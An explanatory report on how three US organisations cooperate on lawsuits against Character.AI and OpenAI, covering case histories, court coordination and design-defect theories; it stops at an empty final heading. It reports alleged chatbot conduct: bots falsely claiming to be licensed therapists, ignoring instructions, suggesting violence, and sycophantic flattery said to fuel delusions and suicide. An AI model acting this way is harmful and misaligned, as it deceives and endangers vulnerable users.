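# How the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Center for Humane Technology work together on chatbot lawsuits

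## The three organisations and how they came together

The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), Tech Justice Law (TJL) and the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) are American organisations that work together on lawsuits against the makers of AI chatbots. SMVLC is a private law firm in Seattle. TJL is a nonprofit that litigates and campaigns, and was called the Tech Justice Law Project until early 2026. CHT, also a nonprofit, studies how technology products are designed and campaigns on the issue. In October 2024, SMVLC and TJL sued Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. With advice from CHT, they represented Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. Suits over OpenAI's ChatGPT followed in 2025.

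The three organisations began in different fields and took up chatbots later. The Social Media Victims Law Center grew out of asbestos litigation, the Tech Justice Law Project out of human rights law, and the Center for Humane Technology out of a protest among technology designers.

### A law firm with roots in asbestos

Matthew Bergman founded SMVLC after three decades of suing asbestos companies on behalf of people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He had left law school in 1989 and had litigated "exactly zero internet cases" since, according to a profile by Pirate Wires, an online publication. In September 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal company documents, and she later testified before Congress about what the company knew of its effects on children. In CAMG's *Lawsuits Against Social Media Giants with Matthew Bergman*, Bergman recalled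 that he already wanted to prevent injuries as well as win compensation for them when he heard her speak. CAMG is a marketing agency that handled the press for SMVLC's launch, so this is Bergman's own account, though the dates are consistent with it.

The Social Media Victims Law Center announced its launch on 15 November 2021, offering help to teenagers harmed by cyberbullying (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2021). That focus is odd in hindsight, because other users do the bullying, while the firm's later cases concentrate on what the companies build. But its legal approach was product liability from the first day, the law that holds makers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew Bergman Recognized in The Trial Lawyer Magazine* (2026) describes the parallel Bergman saw with asbestos: a popular product, a documented link to serious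 harm, and companies that knew of the risk and kept quiet. The link to harm is the weakest part of the comparison, because researchers still argue about how much social media contributes to depression in teenagers, while nobody seriously doubts that asbestos causes mesothelioma.

The Social Media Victims Law Center is large for its niche. A 2026 biography of Bergman from Lewis & Clark Law School, where he teaches, lists more than 2,500 clients, while the firm's "About" page lists nearly 2,000 families. The firm also has relevant experience. Laura Marquez-Garrett, who is named with Bergman on the ChatGPT filings, spent twenty years at large firms specialising in electronic evidence and joined in January 2022 from a practice that mostly defended companies. Marquez-Garrett has since filed more than 600 complaints against technology companies, according to Seton Hall Law School's *Laura Marquez-Garrett*.

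SMVLC probably works on contingency, as American injury firms usually do, but this is not confirmed. Under that arrangement, the client pays nothing up front and the lawyers keep a share of any settlement or award. SMVLC's offer of a free case evaluation to families fits that model, but it includes no percentage or other fee terms.

### A nonprofit that had not planned to sue

Meetali Jain, who founded TJL in 2023, started her career representing people detained on terrorism accusations after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including at Guantanamo Bay. According to Tech Justice Law's *Meet Our Team*, she also organised in South Asian and Muslim communities under surveillance, worked at two private law firms and taught human rights law in the United States and South Africa. She turned to technology in 2017, when she began working on disinformation as campaign and legal director of Avaaz,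 an online campaigning network. In 2021 she moved to Reset Tech, where she concentrated on American technology law and policy.

Jain left policy work out of frustration. In a podcast interview, Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *EVAP Ep 50 Meetali Jain* (2025), she explained that industry lobbyists defeated most bills before they passed, and when a bill did pass, someone immediately challenged it in court as unconstitutional. She reasoned that if the fights were going to end up in court anyway, reformers needed people who specialised in litigation. She planned for TJL to start by supporting cases that private lawyers or state attorneys general had already brought, and to run its own lawsuits later. It would find experts for those existing cases and file amicus briefs, which are arguments from outsiders with an interest in a case.

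The organisation's size fits that plan better than it fits what happened. The team page lists seven people, including a communications consultant and a legal fellow who graduated in May 2026. TJL welcomed its first fellow only in August 2025 (Tech Justice Law Project, *TJLP Welcomes Inaugural Legal Fellow Maddy Batt*, 2025), ten months after the Garcia filing. Melanie Sloan, a senior adviser to the watchdog American Oversight, chairs a board of three. A separate advisory board of six includes the plaintiffs' lawyers Carrie Goldberg and Linda Singer.

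Tech Justice Law Project's *Donate Now* describes TJL as a legal initiative of Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group with US tax-exempt charity status. TJL was therefore a project within another nonprofit and took donations through it. TIME's *Meetali Jain* (2026) calls TJL simply a nonprofit, and having its own board would be consistent with independence, but it is unclear whether TJL has formally left Campaign for Accountability.

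TJL's funding is hard to trace for the same reason. Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a data aggregator's summary of tax filings, shows $4.4 million in grants to the parent between 2020 and 2024, with the New Venture Fund as the largest donor at $1.0 million. Some of the total went to an unrelated programme, the Tech Transparency Project, and some was given before TJL existed, so TJL's own budget can't be worked out from it.

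Press releases collected in Tech Justice Law's *News* still used the name "Tech Justice Law Project" on 30 January 2026 but had switched to "TJL" by 16 March. The old name remains in the website's footer and appeared in a headline as late as August.

### The designers

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, founded CHT in 2018 with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. It grew out of Time Well Spent, Harris's earlier campaign against apps built to capture as much of their users' attention as possible. Raskin had designed infinite scroll, which keeps loading content as the user scrolls. Infinite scroll is one of the features SMVLC now blames for compulsive use in children.

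CHT does not represent clients. On the day of the Garcia filing, it described its people as technology builders, policy experts and communicators, and said its aim was to change the incentives that drive the industry. It raises money from the public, and *Litigation Case Study*, its own account of the Character.AI suit, closes with a request for donations. CHT contributed an explanation, already worked out for social media, of why a company would build a product that is hard to put down. That explanation is useful to a lawyer who has to persuade a court that a design was a choice and not an accident.

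### What makes a product defective

If one electric heater leaves the factory with a frayed wire, that heater has a manufacturing defect. If the company designs a heater that tips over easily and leaves out a cheap switch that would cut the power when it falls, a buyer whose house burns down can claim a design defect. The claim is that the design was unreasonably dangerous, even though the company made the heater as planned. If the company also knew that the heater could set curtains alight from a metre away and printed no warning on the box, that supports a claim of failure to warn, which covers dangers the maker knew of or should have known of.

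Lawyers can usually plead each claim in both negligence and strict liability, as the ChatGPT suits do. The plaintiff has to show that the company was careless to prove negligence, but only that the product was defective under strict liability, where careful conduct by the company is not in itself a defence.

For a chatbot, the missing switch is a safeguard that would end a conversation or point to a crisis line when a user talks of suicide, and the box is the app store listing. In *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology podcast that Harris hosts, Jain said that the stores had until recently listed Character.AI as suitable for users aged 12 and over. Her central allegation was that the company released the app before it had adequate safety measures. Foreseeability also matters, because a company's duty extends to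 harms that a reasonable person would have anticipated.

The product liability approach has a weakness. This area of law grew up around physical goods, so a defendant can argue that software is a service, or that a conversation is speech, and therefore not a product. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, said in the same episode that the case is first of all a claim that AI is a product, with design choices that affect people. She also pointed out that the law varies from state to state, so the same facts could produce a different result elsewhere. In May 2025 the judge in the Garcia case let the claims go forward.

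### Section 230, and why chatbots looked different

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is the older obstacle to suing a social media company. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a defamatory comment, the victim can sue the user but generally not the website.

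Bergman got round Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design features (infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendation algorithms and notifications) rather than users' posts. A federal appeals court ruling, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), showed that this could work. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, and the court held that Section 230 did not protect the company because the claim concerned its own design and not anybody's message. Social Media Victims Law Center's *TIME Magazine Features Matthew P. Bergman and SMVLC* (2025) reports that courts have let more than 1,500 of the firm's social media cases proceed despite Section 230. But the first such trial to end in a verdict for one of the firm's young clients came only in March 2026, when a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube. When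 Garcia went looking for a lawyer, judges had let cases based on this theory proceed, but no jury had yet accepted it.

A chatbot ought to be an easier case than Instagram, where another person wrote the cruel comment a teenager reads. The chatbot's words come from a model that the company built and trained, so there is no third party to blame. Carlton made this argument in the 2024 podcast and concluded that Section 230 was "less relevant here".

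The caution makes sense because Character.AI lets users create characters, and Harris noted how closely that resembles a social network disclaiming responsibility for what its users post. Carlton replied that users supply only a name, a picture and some general instructions, while the company's model generates the dialogue. Jain said her side had created test characters with explicit instructions not to engage in anything sexual, and the characters did so anyway within minutes. If that is typical, it is hard to call the user the author. However, these were the plaintiff's own tests, and Jain gave no figures for how often it happened. She also expected a fight over the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech does not depend on who wrote the words in the way Section 230 does.

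ChatGPT would also have looked familiar to lawyers from the social media cases. In the November 2025 petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), SMVLC and TJL listed the features of ChatGPT that they allege foster dependency: a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that make the software seem human, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user), a push to keep the conversation going, and availability at any hour. If notifications and autoplay replaced the first two, much of the list could come from a complaint against Instagram. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), Jain uses the title phrase to describe chatbots, meaning that the harm is graver and arrives faster. It is also less visible, since a parent may see what a child posts in public but not a private conversation with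 a bot.

### From an email to a lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024 after about ten months of using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, is a lawyer, as she told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), but she needed someone to take the case. Jain told TIME two years later that she believed other lawyers had passed on it because they assumed the company would get it dismissed.

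Garcia emailed Jain on a Friday afternoon, and Jain telephoned her. Jain said in November 2024 that the email came about two months after the death, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism dates the first contact to May 2024. The two dates differ by a few weeks at most.

Jain's accounts of the call itself are harder to reconcile. In 2024 she said she knew within minutes that this was the case her organisation had been expecting. In the December 2025 interview she remembered hanging up and looking up Character.AI, because the last chatbots she had paid attention to were for customer service and "I had no idea what she was talking about". The accounts can both be true, because she had expected generative AI to harm a child sooner or later without knowing that companion apps existed. But the 2024 account, given about two weeks after the filing, makes TJL sound more prepared than it was.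 When Jain asked other organisations, she found that a youth group already knew about the problem because its members' friends were using these apps.

Neither firm's published account explains how SMVLC became involved, who approached whom, or whether Garcia contacted Bergman separately. According to the petition, the two firms have investigated and litigated chatbot harms since July 2024, some two months after Garcia's first contact. TJL had the client but almost no capacity for a large lawsuit, while SMVLC had the staff and three years of experience pleading design defects against technology companies. This probably explains why they worked together, but neither firm has said so.

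It is even less clear when CHT joined. The filing-day press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, names SMVLC and TJL as Garcia's lawyers "with expert consultation from the Center for Humane Technology". CHT was therefore involved by October 2024, and presumably not before Garcia first wrote to Jain that spring. CHT's own case study does not narrow this down, and it is unreliable on dates, since it puts the filing in November. Marquez-Garrett may have known CHT earlier, having been a guest on its podcast, but the biography that mentions the appearance does not date it.

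## The lawsuits and how the two legal teams share them

SMVLC and TJL have brought most of their known chatbot suits as co-counsel, representing the same client in the same case. But they choose partners case by case. TJL filed its first suit against OpenAI with a different firm, Edelson PC, and left that case within three months. McKool Smith, a trial firm, has sued alongside each of them without the other. Two other trial firms, the Lanier Law Firm and Susman Godfrey, have each joined SMVLC and TJL in one known suit.

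| Case | Filed | Defendants | Plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | October 2024 | Character.AI, its founders, Google | SMVLC, TJL |
| A.F. and A.R. (two Texas families) | 9 December 2024 | Character.AI, its founders, Alphabet (Google's parent) | SMVLC, TJL |
| Raine | 26 August 2025 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Edelson PC, TJL (until autumn 2025) |
| Peralta; "T.S."; "Nina" | 16 September 2025 | Character.AI, its founders, Google | SMVLC, McKool Smith |
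| Shamblin | 6 November 2025 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | SMVLC, TJL, Lanier Law Firm |
| Fox; Madden; Brooks; Lacey; Enneking; Irwin | 6 November 2025 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | SMVLC, TJL |
| Suit by a Canadian mother | 11 June 2026 | OpenAI, Sam Altman | SMVLC, TJL, Susman Godfrey |
| Lines | 1 July 2026 | OpenAI | SMVLC, TJL |
| Habib | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | SMVLC, TJL |
| Hill; Works | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | TJL, McKool Smith |

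This table is missing at least two suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts a dozen complaints that TJL and its co-counsel had filed against OpenAI in California state courts before that October, and the table has ten. One of the missing suits may be the one covered in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment. TJL lists press coverage of his suit on its website, but that alone doesn't establish that TJL represents him.

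### The Character.AI suits

The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represent both of Sewell Setzer's parents in the Garcia case. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* lists claims including wrongful death, strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The parents are suing Google because they allege it helped develop and finance the chatbot.

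In December 2024 the same lawyers sued in federal court in Texas on behalf of two more families. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI’s Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024), the complaint alleges that chatbots encouraged a boy, J.F., to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a justified response to limits on his screen time.

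SMVLC filed its next three suits with McKool Smith, two in Colorado and one in New York. They concern Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023, and two girls who survived. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announcement adds the families' allegation that Google's app store rating, which listed Character.AI as safe for children as young as 13, was fraudulent. The announcement credits the Garcia and Texas complaints to SMVLC alone and never mentions TJL.

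Two months later, the firms gave a different count in the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's coordination order, writing that SMVLC and TJL had six cases pending against Character.AI. Garcia, the Texas suit and the three September suits make five lawsuits but six families, so the firms probably counted families. If so, they also counted as joint work three cases that SMVLC had announced with another firm. TJL may have joined those cases later, or the firms may simply have added their clients together.

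### The break with Edelson PC

The Raine case was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports an allegation that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations with technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it when users talked about self-harm.

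TJL and Edelson PC filed that complaint together but describe its origins differently. In the coordination petition of 14 November 2025, TJL and SMVLC stated that TJL began investigating and preparing the case in the summer of 2025, building largely on the Character.AI litigation, and then brought in Edelson PC as co-counsel. They added that TJL was no longer counsel but had been "involved in all aspects" of preparing and filing the original complaint. Edelson PC (2026) lists Raine among its firsts and does not mention TJL. The legal magazine Lawdragon (2026) likewise described Raine as a case that the firm's founder, Jay Edelson, had developed.

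The petition is better evidence than a law firm's marketing page, because lawyers who mislead a court risk sanctions. But it is still TJL's own account, and it omits how much of the work Edelson PC did. In both accounts Edelson PC filed the suit, and nobody seems to dispute that TJL took part in the filing. Edelson PC is wrong to call Raine "the first wrongful death case against an AI company", because SMVLC and TJL filed Garcia ten months earlier.

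TJL's exit came at some point in the eleven weeks between the filing and the petition. The reason is unclear.

### Seven suits in one day

On 6 November 2025, SMVLC and TJL filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Four of the seven concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. TJL says the consequences for the survivors included involuntary hospitalization, damaged careers and debt.

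The plaintiffs in all seven suits blame the same model, GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2025), their central allegation is that OpenAI released it too early, knowing from internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. On that basis, they bring the design defect and failure to warn claims that SMVLC and TJL had already used against Character.AI.

The four families of people who died also claim negligence per se, which treats breaking a law as proof of carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblin family also cites the manslaughter statute. These are civil claims for money and other remedies, so nobody faces prison because of them, even though news coverage uses the terms "assisted suicide" and "involuntary manslaughter."

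The Lanier Law Firm joined only the Shamblin case. Its managing attorney, Rachel Lanier, co-led the trial team that won the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube, according to the firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The plaintiff in that trial was an SMVLC client, so the two firms were also working together outside the chatbot cases. The firms have not said why Lanier was brought into Shamblin, but an obvious reason would be to have an experienced trial lawyer on a case that might reach a jury early.

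### New partners in 2026

The 2026 suits followed the same approach, though the firms involved varied. In June, Susman Godfrey joined SMVLC and TJL in a case for the mother of a ChatGPT user. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* almost certainly covers the same case. It describes a suit that a Canadian woman filed on the same day over her daughter's death. In July, SMVLC and TJL sued without a third firm for Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that Lines, who has bipolar disorder, claims ChatGPT lacked safeguards and drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

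The October filings are the clearest sign that the alliance has no fixed membership. TJL filed three suits in the same court on the same day, one with SMVLC and two with McKool Smith. Tech Justice Law (2026) says the SMVLC case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly led him, unprompted, into conversations about life as suffering. The McKool Smith clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege months of manipulation that ended in psychosis. The split might partly reflect subject matter, since a child's death is closer to SMVLC's usual work, but that can't be the whole explanation because Madden, Brooks and Irwin had brought claims much like those of Hill and Works through SMVLC a year earlier.

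There may have been a fourth suit. Bernard and Hendrix attribute *Gates v. OpenAI*, also filed on 14 October, to TJL and co-counsel, but TJL's announcement two days later covers only three suits.

### Who does what

No public document sets out how SMVLC and TJL divide their tasks. The November 2025 petition comes closest, but it needs some care as a source. It dates the Raine filing to August 2026 in one passage and, correctly, to August 2025 in another. It refers to five suits after Shamblin but lists six, and it gives two different ages for Joshua Enneking. The firms filed the petition eight days after the seven suits, and it seems to have been written in a hurry.

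The petition describes most of the work as joint. Both firms had retained several experts in AI and related fields, and both were looking into dozens of other possible claims against OpenAI. The only investigation it credits to TJL alone is the one done to prepare Raine.

In it, SMVLC and TJL also estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would require depositions (interviews under oath before trial) of at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, as well as terabytes of electronic records. They had a reason to make the job sound big, since they were asking the court to classify the cases as complex. Even so, 60 depositions would be a heavy load for an organisation of TJL's size, though fairly ordinary for a firm with SMVLC's caseload.

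Small details in the petition suggest that SMVLC led on the procedural side. Marquez-Garrett, SMVLC's specialist in electronic evidence, supplied the supporting declaration, and one passage refers to a single "undersigned law firm" as having filed all seven cases. TJL's lawyers also had a practical role. Jain and her colleague Sarah Kay Wiley are both members of the California bar, while Bergman expected to need the court's special permission to appear.

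TJL seems strongest at the start of a case. Garcia first wrote to Jain, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) names Jain among the American lawyers whom Mathias Habib's father found after his son's death. TJL also does work that a firm that depends on settlements has less reason to do. In August 2026, for example, one of its lawyers testified before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights about digital platforms' accountability.

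Most likely, TJL finds and investigates new kinds of case and takes their lessons to policymakers, while SMVLC supplies the staff and systems to run many cases at once. This is an inference from the two organisations' size, history and other work. The table also shows TJL working alongside a private law firm in every suit, which fits this division.

### Putting the cases before one judge

With seven suits in two counties, several judges could have ruled separately on the same questions. To avoid this, California has the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), which puts similar cases from different counties before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case, and the cases need not go to trial together.

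SMVLC, TJL and the Lanier Law Firm took the first step on 14 November 2025, when they petitioned to have their seven cases coordinated with Raine, in which none of them still represented the family. The test for coordination is whether the cases share important questions of fact or law and whether having one judge would serve justice. The lawyers argued that all eight cases involved the same defendants, version of ChatGPT and alleged defects. They said a single judge would spare witnesses from repeated depositions, prevent contradictory rulings and make a general settlement easier to reach.

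Their main precedent was a 1992 decision about breast implants. A trial judge had refused to coordinate 600 suits because the implants, manufacturers and injuries differed, but a California appeals court disagreed. They argued that if those suits had enough in common to be coordinated, eight cases about one chatbot plainly did too.

In December the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, assigned a judge to decide only whether to coordinate the cases (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). While the judge, Stephen Murphy of San Francisco, considered the request, notices arrived for four more cases: First County Bank, DeCruise, Gray and Jacquez.

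OpenAI supported the petition, and the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. Edelson PC represents the Raines and also brought the First County Bank case. That suit is for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. Because the same firm brought both objections, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) mentions objections from only one plaintiffs' lawyer. TJL was therefore on the same side as OpenAI on the petition, against Edelson, TJL's former partner.

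Judge Murphy's order records these positions but not the reasons for them. The most likely objections are delay and loss of control. Raine was filed ten weeks before the November suits, and coordination would tie it to cases that other lawyers were running. Jay Edelson told Lawdragon in January that the way to win was "to keep the cases simple", which is hard in a proceeding with a dozen plaintiffs. But according to the petition, OpenAI had not yet answered any of the complaints and the exchange of evidence had not begun, so Raine had little progress to lose in November.

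OpenAI stood to gain a single set of rulings and fewer depositions of its executives. It probably also wanted a pause in the proceedings, because its motion to halt them was due to be heard on 19 February.

Judge Murphy heard the arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition on 3 February. His order covers twelve cases: the seven from November, Raine and the four later cases. It froze all of them until a permanent judge took over, which made OpenAI's motion unnecessary. During the freeze, the parties could not bring motions over evidence or continue to challenge the complaints, but they still had to discuss outstanding requests for evidence in good faith.

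The order lists 12 cases, but press counts vary. The Daily Journal reported 13, perhaps including a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton that the judge left out because he had no confirmation of proper notice. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported 10 in March.

### Where the coordinated cases stand

Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court now runs the proceeding, JCCP No. 5431. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The San Francisco Focal reported that the total had reached 33 by 1 December. TJL expected its October suits to join the proceeding.

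MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Schulman also approved a leadership structure the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed, with four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a steering committee of six. Rachel Lanier is one of the four co-leads. It is unclear who the other three are, and whether SMVLC, TJL or Edelson PC holds any of the seats. This matters for the alliance because the lead lawyers in coordinated litigation usually direct the common work, including the questioning of company witnesses. The judge told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would change the team if they didn't. He probably meant the warning seriously, given the dispute over coordination.

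His authority stops at California's state courts. In April 2026 Edelson PC filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which are outside the JCCP. The Adams killing has led to suits in both state and federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused in April to throw out a suit for the son's estate merely because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. SMVLC and TJL can therefore avoid contradictory rulings among their California state cases, but not between those cases and the federal ones.

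The largest open question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Earlier California decisions differ. In 2023 a state trial court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook more like a service. The same year a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and looked at each disputed feature separately. The federal judge's approach would suit SMVLC and TJL, who object to particular features in their complaints. Judge Schulman does not appear to have ruled on the question or set a trial date yet.

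## What the Center for Humane Technology contributes

CHT has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers on at least three of the suits: Garcia, the Texas case and Raine. It is an expert consultant, not co-counsel or a party. According to CHT's *Racing to the Wrong Finish Line*, the text of a talk one of its staff gave to European officials, Garcia and her lawyers approached CHT first. It is unclear whether they pay for the advice.

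### Teaching the lawyers how the product works

In its case study of Garcia, the Center for Humane Technology says it trained the legal team on how Character.AI works, researched the app's design and looked for similar psychological risks in other chatbots. It concluded that Sewell Setzer's experience "wasn't a one-off". That helps the lawyers because a pattern across products suggests the problem lies in design choices rather than one freak conversation. But the case study doesn't name the other chatbots or give any figures, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

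CHT's public representatives on the case, Carlton and Pete Furlong, both work on policy. Furlong discussed the app's design in Futurism's *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*. It is unclear whether any CHT engineers took part.

The technical material in Garcia's complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), is uneven. Garcia's lawyers are right that nobody can guarantee a language model will follow a user's instructions. But they also allege that companies design these models to give more weight to patterns in the training data than to those instructions. Developers put a lot of work into making models follow instructions, and a defence expert would probably say so.

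The product tests are more useful. In June 2024, a tester the lawyers call Test User 1 opened a Character.AI account and gave their age as 13. SMVLC and TJL date their joint work on chatbots to July 2024, so TJL or CHT probably ran the test before SMVLC became involved. If CHT ran it, its role began at least four months before the lawsuit.

On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Jain and Carlton described several rounds of testing. The testers created characters that ignored instructions not to be sexual, and they also talked to bots that posed as therapists. Within minutes these bots insisted that they were real, licensed professionals, despite an on-screen notice that everything was made up. Jain said the testers sometimes wondered whether a person had taken over. When a test user talked repeatedly of suicide, no crisis line appeared.

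A few clear failures are good evidence for an allegation that the app lacked a safeguard. Without figures, they don't establish how often a child using the app would run into the same failure.

### From typing dots to a design defect

Anthropomorphic design means design choices that make a chatbot seem human. Garcia's lawyers list many in the complaint, including stuttering, filler words such as "Uhm", realistic voices and characters that deny being software. They also list the three dots that Character.AI displays while it prepares a reply, which in a messaging app mean that somebody is typing.

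The lawyers allege that such cues lead people to treat the software as a person and confide in it. They quote a Google research paper on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, co-written by Character.AI's founders. According to the paper, people "extend social expectations to non-human agents" even when they know what they are talking to, and may respond to a chatbot's confidences with their own. This is good evidence that the founders could have foreseen the problem. On the podcast, Carlton described what is almost certainly the same paper as one about the harms of anthropomorphic design. The LaMDA paper introduced a new model, so that description makes it sound more damning than it is.

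Sewell's mother alleges that he became dependent on Character.AI and that this dependency led to his death. According to the complaint, he withdrew from his family within weeks of starting to use the app, quit the school basketball team and lost so much sleep that the school cited him six times for lateness. He paid the $9.99 monthly subscription from a card meant for snacks. A therapist saw him five times without knowing that he used the app.

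The lawyers then have to argue that the feature is defective under a legal test. American courts usually apply the consumer expectations test, the risk-benefit test, or some mix of the two. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the plaintiff usually points to a safer design that the company could have afforded. Garcia's lawyers address both tests, alleging that the app is "not reasonably safe for ordinary consumers or minor customers" and that safer designs would bring a "negligible, if any, increase in production cost".

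The typing dots fit the risk-benefit test well, since a plain progress bar would also show that a reply is coming. For the wider argument, the lawyers rely on a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, from which they also take their distinction between high-risk and low-risk anthropomorphic design. Public Citizen suggests, for example, that a chatbot could call itself "this model" instead of "I". CHT also uses the "high-risk" label.

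That proposal suits a homework assistant better than Character.AI, where people go to talk to invented characters. A fantasy queen would break character by calling herself "this model". The lawyers have better examples in features that a role-playing app doesn't need, such as bots that claim to be licensed therapists or bring up suicide again after a child has tried to change the subject. The cost is also debatable. Luria supports less human-like chatbots in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* but accepts that designing them "will not be an easy design pursuit".

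Causation is even harder to establish, because Garcia's lawyers blame many features working together over ten months, and Jain acknowledged on the podcast that other things in Sewell's life may have contributed.

Evidence from outside the lawsuits is mixed. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries and found no consistent effect of human-like design on engagement and trust. They did the work at Google Research, and Google is a defendant in Garcia, so the plaintiffs would have reason to examine it closely. An experiment is also weak evidence about the effects of ten months of use by a 14-year-old. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the effects of human-like design often benign but warn that users may form emotional connections and rely on the software too much, which is close to what Garcia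 alleges.

### Flattery, memory and long conversations

ChatGPT is a general assistant, so CHT's analysis of Raine focuses on how the software keeps people talking. CHT's *Key Takeaways* puts follow-up questions first among the GPT-4o features the group blames, ahead of the human-like manner, flattery and memory that SMVLC and TJL later cited too.

In a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become "less reliable in long interactions". If so, the follow-up questions weaken the safeguards by lengthening conversations. This is probably the best design argument in the ChatGPT cases, since it depends on the company's own account of its product.

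CHT also published counts from Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. The difference is weak evidence because chatbots tend to write much longer messages than their users, and the counts don't separate encouragement from attempts to dissuade him. A tenfold rise in self-harm flags over four months is stronger evidence. If OpenAI's software flagged the danger and ChatGPT continued the conversations anyway, the company can't easily argue that it had no way of detecting the danger.

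CHT proposes safer designs that would turn off human-like behaviour by default, limit daily use and end dangerous conversations. It also wants ChatGPT to use its memory to recognise a person in crisis. CHT therefore objects to what OpenAI used memory for, rather than to memory itself. The evidence on memory is limited. Georgetown Law (2025) calls for controlled experiments comparing short and long memory to measure the risk of sycophancy, which suggests that good public measurements are lacking.

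Sycophancy itself is better documented. According to *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025), OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that it had made the model's personality too sycophantic. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) gives an example from Jacob Irwin's suit, in which ChatGPT praised his theory of faster-than-light travel as among the "most robust" ever proposed. Irwin alleges that the flattery helped push him into psychosis.

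By August 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5 was significantly less sycophantic than GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). The improvement suggests a safer design was possible, though not necessarily in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out.

### Publicity and policy

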